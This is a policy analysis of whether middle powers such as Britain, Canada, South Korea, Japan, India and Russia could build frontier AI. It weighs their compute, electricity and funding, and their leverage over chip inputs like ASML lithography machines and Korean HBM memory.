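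Electricity is a worse problem in Britain than in most of Europe. British industry paid about 26 pence per kilowatt-hour in 2023, roughly four times the American price. At those prices, a 100-megawatt data centre running at full capacity would pay about £170 million a year more than an American one. Very large users pay less than the average, and the government has promised discounts of up to 2.4 pence in designated AI zones, but neither eliminates the difference.

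*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, concludes that fully homegrown AI is not realistic for Britain, economically or practically. The government's action plan already counts computing at foreign partners' sites as one of three tiers of supply, alongside public and private machines in Britain. Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, reports that George Williamson, who heads the Alan Turing Institute, wants Britain to have its own AI because others could cut off foreign systems. The worry is sound, but it doesn't show that Britain could build a replacement at the frontier.

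### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Canada does have a developer headquartered at home, Cohere, which started in Toronto in 2019. It sells models and an AI productivity service to companies and governments, many of which want to keep control of their data. Its revenue was $240 million in 2025, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). In October 2026 it completed the first part of a funding round that it hopes will reach C$7 billion (about US$5 billion), at a valuation of C$35.7 billion.

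The Canadian government will provide up to C$1.6 billion of this in stages. In return, Cohere must keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, create 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to more computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). That C$1.7 billion is about US$1.2 billion, slightly less than Anthropic agreed to pay each month for SpaceX's Colossus data centres.

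Ottawa's full investment would buy about 4.5% of Cohere at the announced valuation. Ottawa could withhold later payments if Cohere broke its promises, but it couldn't order Cohere to join a national program. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, leads the funding round, and the other investors include Nvidia.

Cohere is also becoming partly German through a merger with Aleph Alpha, a developer from Heidelberg. The companies signed the agreement in September 2026, but regulators had not yet approved it. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the new company will have over 1,000 employees and headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. Cohere's shareholders will get about 90% of it, and the German government is set to become an anchor customer, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*.

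Aleph Alpha brings government contacts and some good researchers, but not a frontier model. People once saw it as Germany's answer to OpenAI, but it has stopped developing large language models to focus on specialised applications, Mukherjee and Ersen reported for Reuters. It had raised only about $126 million in venture funding. Samuel Weinbach, the Aleph Alpha co-founder who will run the combined company's research, said on stage that the new company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic.

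Cohere's revenue doesn't support the idea that Canada could build frontier AI on its own. Its annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to September (Dina, 2026, *'Frontier fatalism'*). If it grew that much in 2026, it would reach about $640 million, or 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue that summer. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay proposing a joint project of middle powers, says that Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha have not come close to matching the frontier. Under its proposal, the project would absorb their staff but not their structures. Even Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, thinks that countries will need partners for parts of the technology. He wants democracies to pool their money behind a few "champions" (Fortune, 2026), of which Cohere would presumably be one.

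Canada and Germany announced a technology alliance in early 2026. It covers AI research, talent and secure computing, but it rests on a declaration of intent and doesn't oblige either side to supply chips or money. Soltys reports that the merged company will keep a research centre in Heidelberg, so if the two countries fell out, Canada would have the legal headquarters and Germany would have part of the research staff.

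### Canada's compute and hydroelectric power

Canada has recently become more serious about public compute. A C$700 million increase brings its AI Compute Access Fund, which helps companies rent computing power, to C$1 billion (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds*). The fund will now pay 80% of the cost if companies buy from a sovereign provider (Nichols, 2026, *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access*). Canada has also agreed to join the European supercomputer program (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*).

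Canada's biggest plan is a proposal in the November 2026 budget to financially back 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026). Judging by the chips planned for Stargate UAE, this could hold between 630,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents. That would be a large amount for a country of 40 million people, but no more than a seventh of what OpenAI alone was on course to have at the end of 2026. The capacity is also meant to help smaller start-ups that larger buyers are crowding out, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026), but a single frontier program would need most of it.

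| Compute | H100-equivalents | Who decides how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | 1.6 million | Alphabet |
| Isambard-AI, running now | About 5,400 | British government |
| British public target for 2030 | About 110,000 | British government |
| Anthropic's site in Nova Scotia, late 2027 | 120,000–190,000 | Anthropic |
| Canada's 500-megawatt plan | 630,000–1 million | Canadian providers and their customers |

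The energy company EverWind plans to build a 95-megawatt data centre in Cape Breton, Nova Scotia. It will run Anthropic's Claude models, according to *Anthropic revealed as client for EverWind’s $10B Nova Scotia data centre* (McIntyre, 2026). Canada will get construction work and some tax revenue, but no say over the models.

Canada gets more than half its electricity from hydroelectric dams, but it has less to spare than it used to. Dry years cut Quebec's electricity exports sharply in 2023 and 2024, and the province now decides which large users may connect. British Columbia planned to offer AI and other data centres 400 megawatts over two years. Alberta, whose grid runs mostly on gas, capped new large connections at 1,200 megawatts through 2028.

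Two projects in Labrador, Churchill Falls and Gull Island, would add 14,000 megawatts of power, according to Digital Journal's *Canada puts $10B behind landmark $70B electricity build* (2026). That is more than twice what OpenAI expected to be using at the end of 2026, but most of it probably won't arrive before the mid-2030s. An AI project that needs power in 2028 would have to compete with homes and factories for the existing supply.

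### The bomb Britain built alone

Britain has built a very expensive technology alone before, after starting as a junior partner. Its scientists joined the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, under an agreement that promised cooperation. In August 1946 the United States passed the McMahon Act, which made sharing atomic information with any foreign country a crime. Many members of Congress who voted for it didn't know about the wartime agreement. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb anyway, and Britain tested one off Australia on October 3, 1952.

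The British government had spent nearly £100 million on its atomic bomb programme by late 1951, or about 0.15% of national output a year. The spending was so well hidden in the accounts that Winston Churchill was surprised to find it when he returned to office. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 equals about 1.2% of British GDP, eight times that share. Close to 5,000 people worked on building the plutonium reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, but the group that designed the bomb began with a few dozen.

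The knowledge these people brought home mattered a great deal. About two dozen members of the British mission had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who led the design of Britain's. Others had learned about reactors at a joint laboratory in Canada. But the Americans had kept the British out of Hanford, where they made their plutonium, so Britain had to work out large-scale production for itself. It didn't fully understand how energy builds up in a reactor's graphite, and in 1957 a Windscale reactor caught fire during an attempt to release that energy.

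Going alone also improved Britain's bargaining position. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons information again. The Soviet launch of Sputnik also helped bring about the agreement. Canada had uranium, a working reactor and many of the same scientists, but chose not to build a bomb.

The atomic case shows that junior partners can sometimes build alone, and it resembles AI in some ways. A foreign legislature can end cooperation with little regard for its allies, and researchers who have worked on the leading project can save a new one years of mistakes. If a few hundred experienced people left Google DeepMind for a British program, they would know which methods work and which experiments to skip.

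Timing is the main difference. Britain's bomb came seven years after the first American one but could still destroy a city, and so deter an enemy. A frontier model that arrived seven years late would be nearly worthless. If a leading developer's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase about 600-fold in that time. Britain could also finish an arsenal and then spend much less maintaining it, whereas a frontier program needs a bigger budget every year.

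Britain also had more control over its nuclear materials than it would have over AI chips. It could make its own plutonium, and it had a claim on half the uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the United States badly needed. In 1948 Britain used that claim as leverage, giving up its share for two years in return for technical information. American companies would design the chips for a British AI program, and a Taiwanese company would make them. Britain's best-known chip company, Arm, designs processor technology that many data centres use, but the Japanese company SoftBank owns most of Arm, whose technology can't replace Nvidia's AI chips or TSMC's factories.

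### What London and Ottawa could threaten

Neither Britain nor Canada can credibly threaten to leave a joint project and build frontier AI alone. Matching OpenAI's compute budget in 2028 would take 5% to 15% of Britain's GDP or 9% to 26% of Canada's. Both can buy American chips freely today, but the US government could change that within days.

Britain's best alternative to a joint project of middle powers is a better deal with the United States. Leicht expects Washington to offer data centres and exemptions from export controls to draw allies away from such a project, and names Britain as a likely recipient. The offer would give Britain a reason to leave, which the other members should take seriously, but Britain would have to make concessions in return. Talks on the 2025 technology agreement have restarted, but the two governments still haven't agreed on Britain's digital tax and online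 safety rules.

Canada's alternative is weaker but less dependent on the United States. It could rely on Cohere's models for government work and share the cost with Germany. If Canada and Germany left a joint project together, they would take Cohere, German borrowing power and some Canadian electricity with them. That would hurt the project more than losing Canada alone, but the two countries would still buy their chips from American companies.

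## South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands

A British or Canadian program would buy its chips from American designers, who depend on suppliers in four other states. The Netherlands makes the EUV machines, Taiwan makes and packages the chips, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Japan makes many of the tools and chemicals that all the chip factories use. None of the four has a frontier developer, and their bargaining power comes mainly from their ability to withhold these products.

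### ASML and the American parts in its machines

ASML's EUV machines cost $150 million to $350 million each and take 12 to 18 months to build, according to PolicyRisk's *EUV Lithography Scanner (ASML)*. Three American start-ups hope to generate EUV light with particle accelerators, but outside experts cited in Washington Examiner's *Semiconductor supplier ASML continues to dominate, but for how long?* think a commercial version could take many years. China reportedly has a prototype that won't be commercially viable before 2030, and CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) warns that Beijing has overstated such breakthroughs before. A buyer who lost access to ASML would probably have no substitute until the 2030s.

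ASML's EUV monopoly depends on foreign parts. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* reports that ASML makes only about 15% of each EUV machine itself. The mirrors and the main laser come from Germany. The light source comes from Cymer in San Diego, according to LightSource's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*. ASML has owned Cymer since 2013, but the factory is in the United States, so the US government could block exports of the light sources and prevent ASML from finishing new machines.

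In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, buying more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they didn't, BIS could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

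This time the Dutch are resisting a US bill to curb ASML's sales. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in late November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) calls the statement one of the government's strongest warnings yet. If the bill passes, the government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

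However, the Dutch government is fighting to protect ASML's $9 billion of sales to China, so it would find it very hard to stop the company's larger sales to everyone else.

### Taiwan's factories

Taiwan's lead in AI chips involves many companies besides TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* counts 150 Taiwanese suppliers for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform alone. TSMC also makes OpenAI's first in-house chip.

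Estimates of how long it would take to replace TSMC vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites one report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up, and a discussion predicting microprocessor output at "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". Taipei Times (2023) reported that the Economist Intelligence Unit saw South Korea and Japan as the obvious alternatives but expected moving production there to take years and massive investment. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Taiwan's government has called such a shift impossible.

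For AI chips, the shorter estimates may be closer to the truth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four leading American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment took most of the rest. ITIF (2025) puts Taiwan's share of capacity for the most complex logic chips at 92%. In theory, the factories outside Taiwan that hold the other 8% could have met well over half of the four designers' needs if they had made nothing else. But a designer has to rework a chip for each factory's process, which can take a year or more, and AI's share of the wafers is rising.

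The designers have less flexibility in packaging. They already take 80% to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging output, so they can't get much more of it by outbidding phone makers.

TSMC also needs American suppliers. Lin reports in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that US companies have 96% of the market for chip design software and at least 90% of the market for several kinds of tools that deposit thin films on wafers. The data are from around 2021, but Lin expects no dramatic changes. Without updates, spare parts and new tools, TSMC's plants would run for a while and then deteriorate.

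### Korean memory

Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 88% of the HBM market, according to closelooknet (2026). The figure is rough, but it is consistent with Micron, an American company, being the only other large producer. If both Korean companies stopped selling HBM, Micron would have to make about eight times as much as it does now to meet the same demand.

HBM made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost by the end of 2025, and all three producers had effectively sold out by May 2026. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, even though big customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines to equip them. New investment evidently takes at least a year and a half to increase supply. Replacing most of the Korean output would probably take two to four years.

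The US government has shown that it can stop Korean HBM from reaching a customer. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, just before American controls closed that market. The US government also has power over Korean companies' factories in China, which make ordinary memory with American tools. In 2025 it replaced the factories' standing permission to receive those tools with annual approvals.

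### Japan's tools and chemicals

Japan has many smaller monopolies. Screen and Tokyo Electron make 96% of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that takes the circuit pattern. Japanese companies also make most of the world's EUV photoresist. JEOL and NuFlare make 91% of the electron-beam tools for specialised lithography. By Lin's figures, Japan supplies 53% of advanced photomasks, the stencils for the circuits, and 60% of the tools for one important kind of etching.

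Some of these products would be hard to replace quickly, because a chipmaker has to test a new chemical or tool for months before using it on expensive wafers. Others already have competitors. American companies make 40% of advanced photomasks, for example, and several other countries make wafer handlers, so Japan's 88% share of those matters less.

The replacement times for Korean and Japanese inputs in this table are rough estimates.

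| Input | Main supplier's share | Time to replace it | What gives Washington power over the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands, 100% | Probably into the 2030s | Light source from San Diego |
| Leading-edge AI chips | Taiwan, about 90% | From 20 months to many years | Tools, design software, military support |
| HBM | South Korea, about 88% | Two to four years | Tools, Micron, military alliance |
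| Photoresist coating machines | Japan, 96% | Several years | Military alliance, access to the US market |

### South Korea's national model contest

South Korea has made the most serious attempt of the four to build its own models. In June 2025 the government launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies and agencies could adapt. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

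Judges eliminated two of the first five teams in January 2026. One belonged to Naver, South Korea's main search company, whose model had reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Motif, a start-up, later joined as a fourth contestant and was the surprise loser of the second round in August.

| Team | Result | Score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | Out in January | – |
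| NC AI | Out in January | – |
| Motif | Out in August | 47 |
| Upstage | Still competing | 37 |
| SK Telecom | Still competing | 35 |
| LG AI Research | Still competing | 31 |

The scores come from Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The index combines results from several tests of ability. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that Motif's score ranked tenth in the world and was the highest outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and the judges thought Motif's model was less useful in practice. During the contest, people also suspected teams of tuning their models to the tests. Officials told 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, that the company behind the index had found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

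The government chose the more usable models, which makes sense for a program meant to serve factories and ministries. But it dropped the contestant that had come closest to the frontier, which is an odd choice if the goal is to reach it.

The contest gives the teams little compute. Each finalist gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from 768 in the first half. Renting them costs around 40 billion won ($30 million). They are equivalent to roughly 2,300 H100s, about 0.14% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Ranking tenth in the world with so few resources suggests that South Korea has very good engineers.

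The government has since decided that the contest isn't enough. It will put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a separate frontier project, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Of this, 3.9 trillion won is meant to pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. Companies have to match the public money. The stated aim is to compete with leading Chinese open-weight models, which are some months behind the frontier.

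A Rubin chip should do 8-bit arithmetic eight or nine times as fast as an H100, so the Korean project's 10,000 Rubin chips would have the power of 80,000 to 90,000 H100s. OpenAI was on course to have about 80 times as much computing power by the end of 2026, before the Korean project begins in March 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, who pointed out a problem with the whole plan. The original contest was also supposed to produce a frontier model, but, as Choi put it, "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

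South Korea is due to receive many more chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply it with over 260,000, equivalent to between 650,000 and 940,000 H100s. Naver was to get 60,000, and the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai were each to get up to 50,000. The companies want most of theirs for factories, robots, cars and cloud services. Even if the government took all 260,000 for one program, it would have at most about a seventh of the compute OpenAI is expected to have at the end of 2026.

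### Japan, Rapidus and the other two

Japan has promised more public money than South Korea, but mostly for making chips. In late 2024 the government announced over ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of support for semiconductors and AI through fiscal 2030. The best-known recipient is Rapidus, which eight Japanese firms founded in 2022 to make leading-edge chips in Hokkaido. It made prototype 2-nanometre transistors in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. Public support for Rapidus should reach about ¥2.9 trillion by fiscal 2027, and the company will need trillions of yen more.

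If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will depend less on Taiwan. But the company uses EUV machines from ASML and a manufacturing process that it developed with IBM, so it would still be vulnerable to American pressure. It also has to find customers. TSMC has decades of experience in getting a high proportion of working chips from each wafer, and Rapidus still has much work to do to get from prototype transistors to mass production of good processors.

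Japan's model projects are smaller. A government program called GENIAC has subsidised computing for developers since 2024, including Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that trains its own models. The main public AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 Nvidia H200s, slightly more compute than Britain's Isambard-AI. In December 2025 the government was planning to provide about ¥1 trillion over five years (roughly $1.3 billion a year) for a new company, with SoftBank and Preferred Networks, that would build a model with around a trillion parameters. SoftBank has invested more than $30 billion in OpenAI, several times the total for the five-year plan.

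Taiwan and the Netherlands hardly compete in frontier AI. Taiwan's public TAIDE models are built on Meta's open-weight Llama. The Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn used 120 H100s to adapt another Llama model in about four weeks. The Dutch government gave €13.5 million to GPT-NL, a language model trained on lawfully obtained data. These projects may help with local languages and public services, but they contribute little to building frontier AI.

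Even with more money, all four would have trouble finding electricity:

- Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025 and imports almost all its fuel. During the Iran war it reportedly had liquefied gas for only 11 days, and TSMC uses more than 10% of its electricity, according to Wccftech. Since 2024 the state power company has refused new data centres above 5 megawatts in the north.
- South Korea's plants and its customers are far apart. Users who want 10 megawatts or more have to pass a grid assessment, and the Nvidia order would need about 740 megawatts for its chips and servers.
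- In Japan, large data centres near Tokyo may wait up to ten years for a connection. The east and west of the country also run at different frequencies and can exchange only about 2 gigawatts.
- Thousands of Dutch companies are waiting for larger grid connections, and since 2022 the government has limited the largest data centres to two areas.

Matching OpenAI's compute budget in 2028 would cost about 5% to 14% of Japan's GDP, 11% to 33% of South Korea's, 15% to 46% of the Netherlands' and 23% to 70% of Taiwan's. All four could run good open-weight models for their own use, but none could credibly threaten to leave a joint project and build frontier AI alone. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would still have to buy chips from Taiwan.

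### If South Korea stopped selling memory

The four states could also threaten to stop supplying an input. Suppose South Korea left a joint project on bad terms and stopped all HBM exports on January 1, 2027. Existing chips would keep running, so no model would go offline. Memory already at the packaging plants would go into new chips, and finished chips would go into data centres that were nearly ready. A reasonable guess is that this pipeline would keep supplying new chips for about four months.

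After that, only Micron's memory would be left. The table follows a developer that starts with 7 million H100-equivalents and whose stock would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year. It assumes the developer gets 12% of the new chips it would have received, in line with Micron's share of the market.

| Date | Compute without the cut-off | Compute with the cut-off | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 7 million | 7 million | 100% |
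| End of April 2027 | 9.5 million | 9.5 million | 100% |
| End of 2027 | 17.5 million | 10.5 million | 60% |
| End of 2028 | 43.8 million | 13.6 million | 31% |

The developer would see no effect for four months, but would lose two-fifths of its expected compute by the end of the year and more than two-thirds a year later. It could partly offset the loss with slower memory, better training methods or chips now used to serve paying customers. Micron would expand as fast as it could, and the US government might make it supply American developers first. Still, this would severely set back every American frontier developer, and South Korea could do it without any models of its own.

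ASML's monopoly is the hardest of the four to replace, but a Dutch cut-off would be among the slowest to do harm. If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, TSMC could keep using those it has. AI took about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, and if that use grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take 28% in 2026 and 69% in 2027. AI companies could therefore outbid phone makers for existing capacity until about 2028, or longer if each wafer yields more computing. If ASML also withdrew its engineers and spare parts, the existing machines would begin to fail much sooner.

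At the other extreme, photoresist spoils within months, so chipmakers can't keep a large reserve. A complete Japanese embargo could stop some factories within a few months.

### A Taiwan shock

A Chinese invasion could also cut off Taiwan's chip supply, even if Taiwan wanted to keep exporting. Xi Jinping has ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, according to Lawfare. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and companies found no good short-term response to the resulting loss of chips. RAND concluded that the countries best able to withstand the loss would have the upper hand.

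Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. This method captures indirect links, since a company that buys no chips may depend on them through a supplier's machines or parts. Epoch AI used it to model both a Taiwan shock and a wider separation of the Chinese and US economies.

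Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output (Insurance Journal, 2026). That scenario includes much more than a chip shortage. *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* (Asia Business Daily) reports that China would lose 11% of GDP and the United States 6.6%. Taiwan would lose 40%, South Korea 23% and Japan 14.7%. About two-thirds of South Korea's loss would come from the chip shortage, even though the country is a major chipmaker itself.

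These estimates cover whole economies, and the picture is probably different for frontier AI. American developers get nearly all their new chips from Taiwan, while Huawei makes most of its chips in China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering a ban on local companies using foreign factories for advanced chips. A Taiwan shock could therefore hurt China's economy more than America's, but American AI companies more than Chinese ones. If Taiwan's government wanted to use its chips as leverage, it would have more power over American AI than Epoch AI's ratio suggests, but it would be using that power against the country it most needs for its defence.

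### Would any of them stop selling?

One reason to take a South Korean threat to withhold HBM seriously is that its customers have more money at stake than it does. The four American chip designers spent about $30 billion on HBM in 2025, judging by Epoch AI's component figures, while the four biggest American technology companies had capital budgets of $413 billion. Much of that $413 billion would have been worth little without memory. Losing the HBM sales would have cost South Korea about 1.5% of GDP, which is painful but bearable for a government that believed its security was at stake. No customer could replace the memory within a year, so South Korea might need to hold out for only a few months.

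Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not stop chip shipments during their recent trade talks with the United States, although all three had their chip monopolies at the time. In 2025 Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion, mainly to get lower tariffs. Taiwan agreed in January 2026 that its companies would invest $250 billion. The United States also keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan, and sells Taiwan most of its weapons. A government facing North Korea or China would need a very strong reason to risk that protection over its share of an AI project.

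The companies would also resist an embargo. Foreign investors own roughly half of Samsung and SK Hynix and over 70% of TSMC. A supplier country can't easily punish just one other country, because SK Hynix sells memory to Nvidia, which sells chips to almost everyone. An embargo against the United States would also hurt the supplier country's partners and its own companies, which are waiting for their Nvidia orders.

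Japan tried something similar on a small scale. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it began requiring individual licences for three chipmaking materials sold to South Korea, including some photoresists and hydrogen fluoride. Korean factories kept running. Their owners found other suppliers, including a Belgian plant part-owned by a Japanese company, and Korean firms learned to make purer hydrogen fluoride. Japanese exports of that chemical to South Korea fell by about three-quarters in 2020, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Japan hadn't imposed a full embargo, and hydrogen fluoride is far easier to make than HBM, but the restrictions still helped create new competitors for Japanese companies.

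A complete embargo by any of the four therefore looks unlikely, except perhaps in response to an American cut-off. A change in which customers are served first is more plausible. When every stack of memory already has a buyer, SK Hynix loses little revenue by moving a joint project's order ahead of Nvidia's, and Seoul could describe the change as industrial policy. American developers would get their chips some months later than planned. Washington could still retaliate, but it would have a weaker case than after an embargo. The tactic would stop working once memory was no longer scarce, and customers are offering to pay for new SK Hynix production lines to end the shortage.

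## India and Russia

Neither India nor Russia makes an input as hard to replace as Korean memory or Dutch lithography machines, so each country's bargaining power would have to come from what it could build. India can buy as many American chips as it can afford but has spent little on them. Russia's government is willing to spend on whatever it considers vital, but sanctions have kept it from buying advanced chips since 2022.

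### The IndiaAI Mission

In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year program with a budget of ₹104 billion, or about $1.1 billion. It originally aimed for 10,000 AI chips, and PIB, the government's press office, now counts 38,000. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that the government is adding 20,000 more. If the average chip matched an H100, the 38,000 would equal about 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but some are much weaker.

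Private cloud companies own the chips. IndiaAI pays roughly 40% of the bill when approved start-ups, researchers or agencies use them. A veda.ng comparison of the program's publicity with parliamentary records found that IndiaAI had received ₹4 billion, or 3.9% of its budget, by February 2026. It also cites an Economic Times report that the companies had committed 33,099 chips, of which IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 and users were running 7,418.

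Spending is low partly because the subsidy is for computing time, so it costs nothing while the chips sit idle. Strict eligibility rules may be one cause of the low use. But chips are scarce elsewhere, so the idle ones also suggest that India has too few funded teams able to use a large cluster. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that the chips' owners would probably look for customers abroad.

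OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is 45 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget and over 1,000 times what the mission had received by February. The Indian government could find $50 billion once, as that is about 60% of its annual defence budget. But matching OpenAI in 2028 would take 5% to 15% of India's GDP. That is about the same share as for Britain, but the average Indian earns about a twentieth as much as the average Briton.

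Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that even the current budget is misspent, because more than 40% of it goes to computing, which gets cheaper every year anyway, while good data in India's many languages needs public support. That is probably right for a program meant to serve Indian users. It would be bad advice for a frontier program, but India isn't attempting one. Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* describes the government's aim as using AI in farming, health care and education. In July 2026 the government also approved a chipmaking program with about 12 times the IndiaAI budget, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026).

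### Sarvam

Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2023, is India's nearest equivalent to Mistral. According to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, it has trained models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which the government lists among the notable results of its support for 20 Indian model projects. The state reportedly paid 40% of the $26 million bill for Sarvam to use 4,096 H100s for six months. Those chips provide nearly twice the computing power that each finalist in South Korea's contest gets, but about 0.25% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

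Sarvam reports that its larger model scores 81.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, which puts it between Mistral's Magistral Medium and DeepSeek V3.1. The model does worse at practical work. Sarvam reports a score of 45% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5% half a year earlier. Construction World reports that Indian models sometimes beat the leading ones on regional tests, particularly at understanding documents. This is plausible, because foreign developers have less reason to perfect their models in Odia or Kannada.

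Sarvam's funding is much smaller than the leaders'. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes a $300 million funding round at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in May 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

### Who will own India's data centres

Private companies plan to spend far more in India than the government does. Google has announced $15 billion over five years for a gigawatt-scale AI campus at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, and Microsoft has announced $17.5 billion over four years. Reliance, Mukesh Ambani's energy and telecoms conglomerate, has pledged about $110 billion over seven years, and Adani, another Indian conglomerate, has pledged $100 billion by 2035.

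At a full gigawatt, Google's campus at Visakhapatnam could hold more compute than SpaceX's Colossus 2 has now, and over 30 times as much as all the IndiaAI chips. But Google will decide what runs there. Indian ownership of a site may not give India much more control, because the conglomerates want American companies as tenants and partners, and Adani is helping to build Google's campus. The government encourages this arrangement, and its 2026 budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve the world from Indian data centres.

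India has enough electricity. The 5 or 6 gigawatts that OpenAI expected to be using at the end of 2026 would be about 3% of the country's average output. But much of the new supply is solar, so data centres need batteries or coal power at night. Big sites may also struggle to get grid connections and cooling water.

India's engineers are its main strength, but many of the best leave. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that about four-fifths of those with first degrees from India were working or studying elsewhere, down from nearly all in 2019. One of India's emigrants, Ashish Vaswani, is listed first on the 2017 Google paper that introduced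 the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A few hundred such people could staff an Indian program, but they would want chips and salaries that India doesn't yet offer.

### Russian models and their Chinese foundations

Two companies lead Russian AI: Sber, a state-controlled group built around the country's largest bank, and Yandex, which runs its main search engine. In November 2025 Sber published the weights of a 702-billion-parameter preview of its GigaChat model. It presented newer versions a year later, according to the Reuters report *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (AsiaOne, 2026). A Sberbank executive has claimed that the 2025 preview matched ChatGPT 5.0, but independent evidence is scarce. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, mainly the state.

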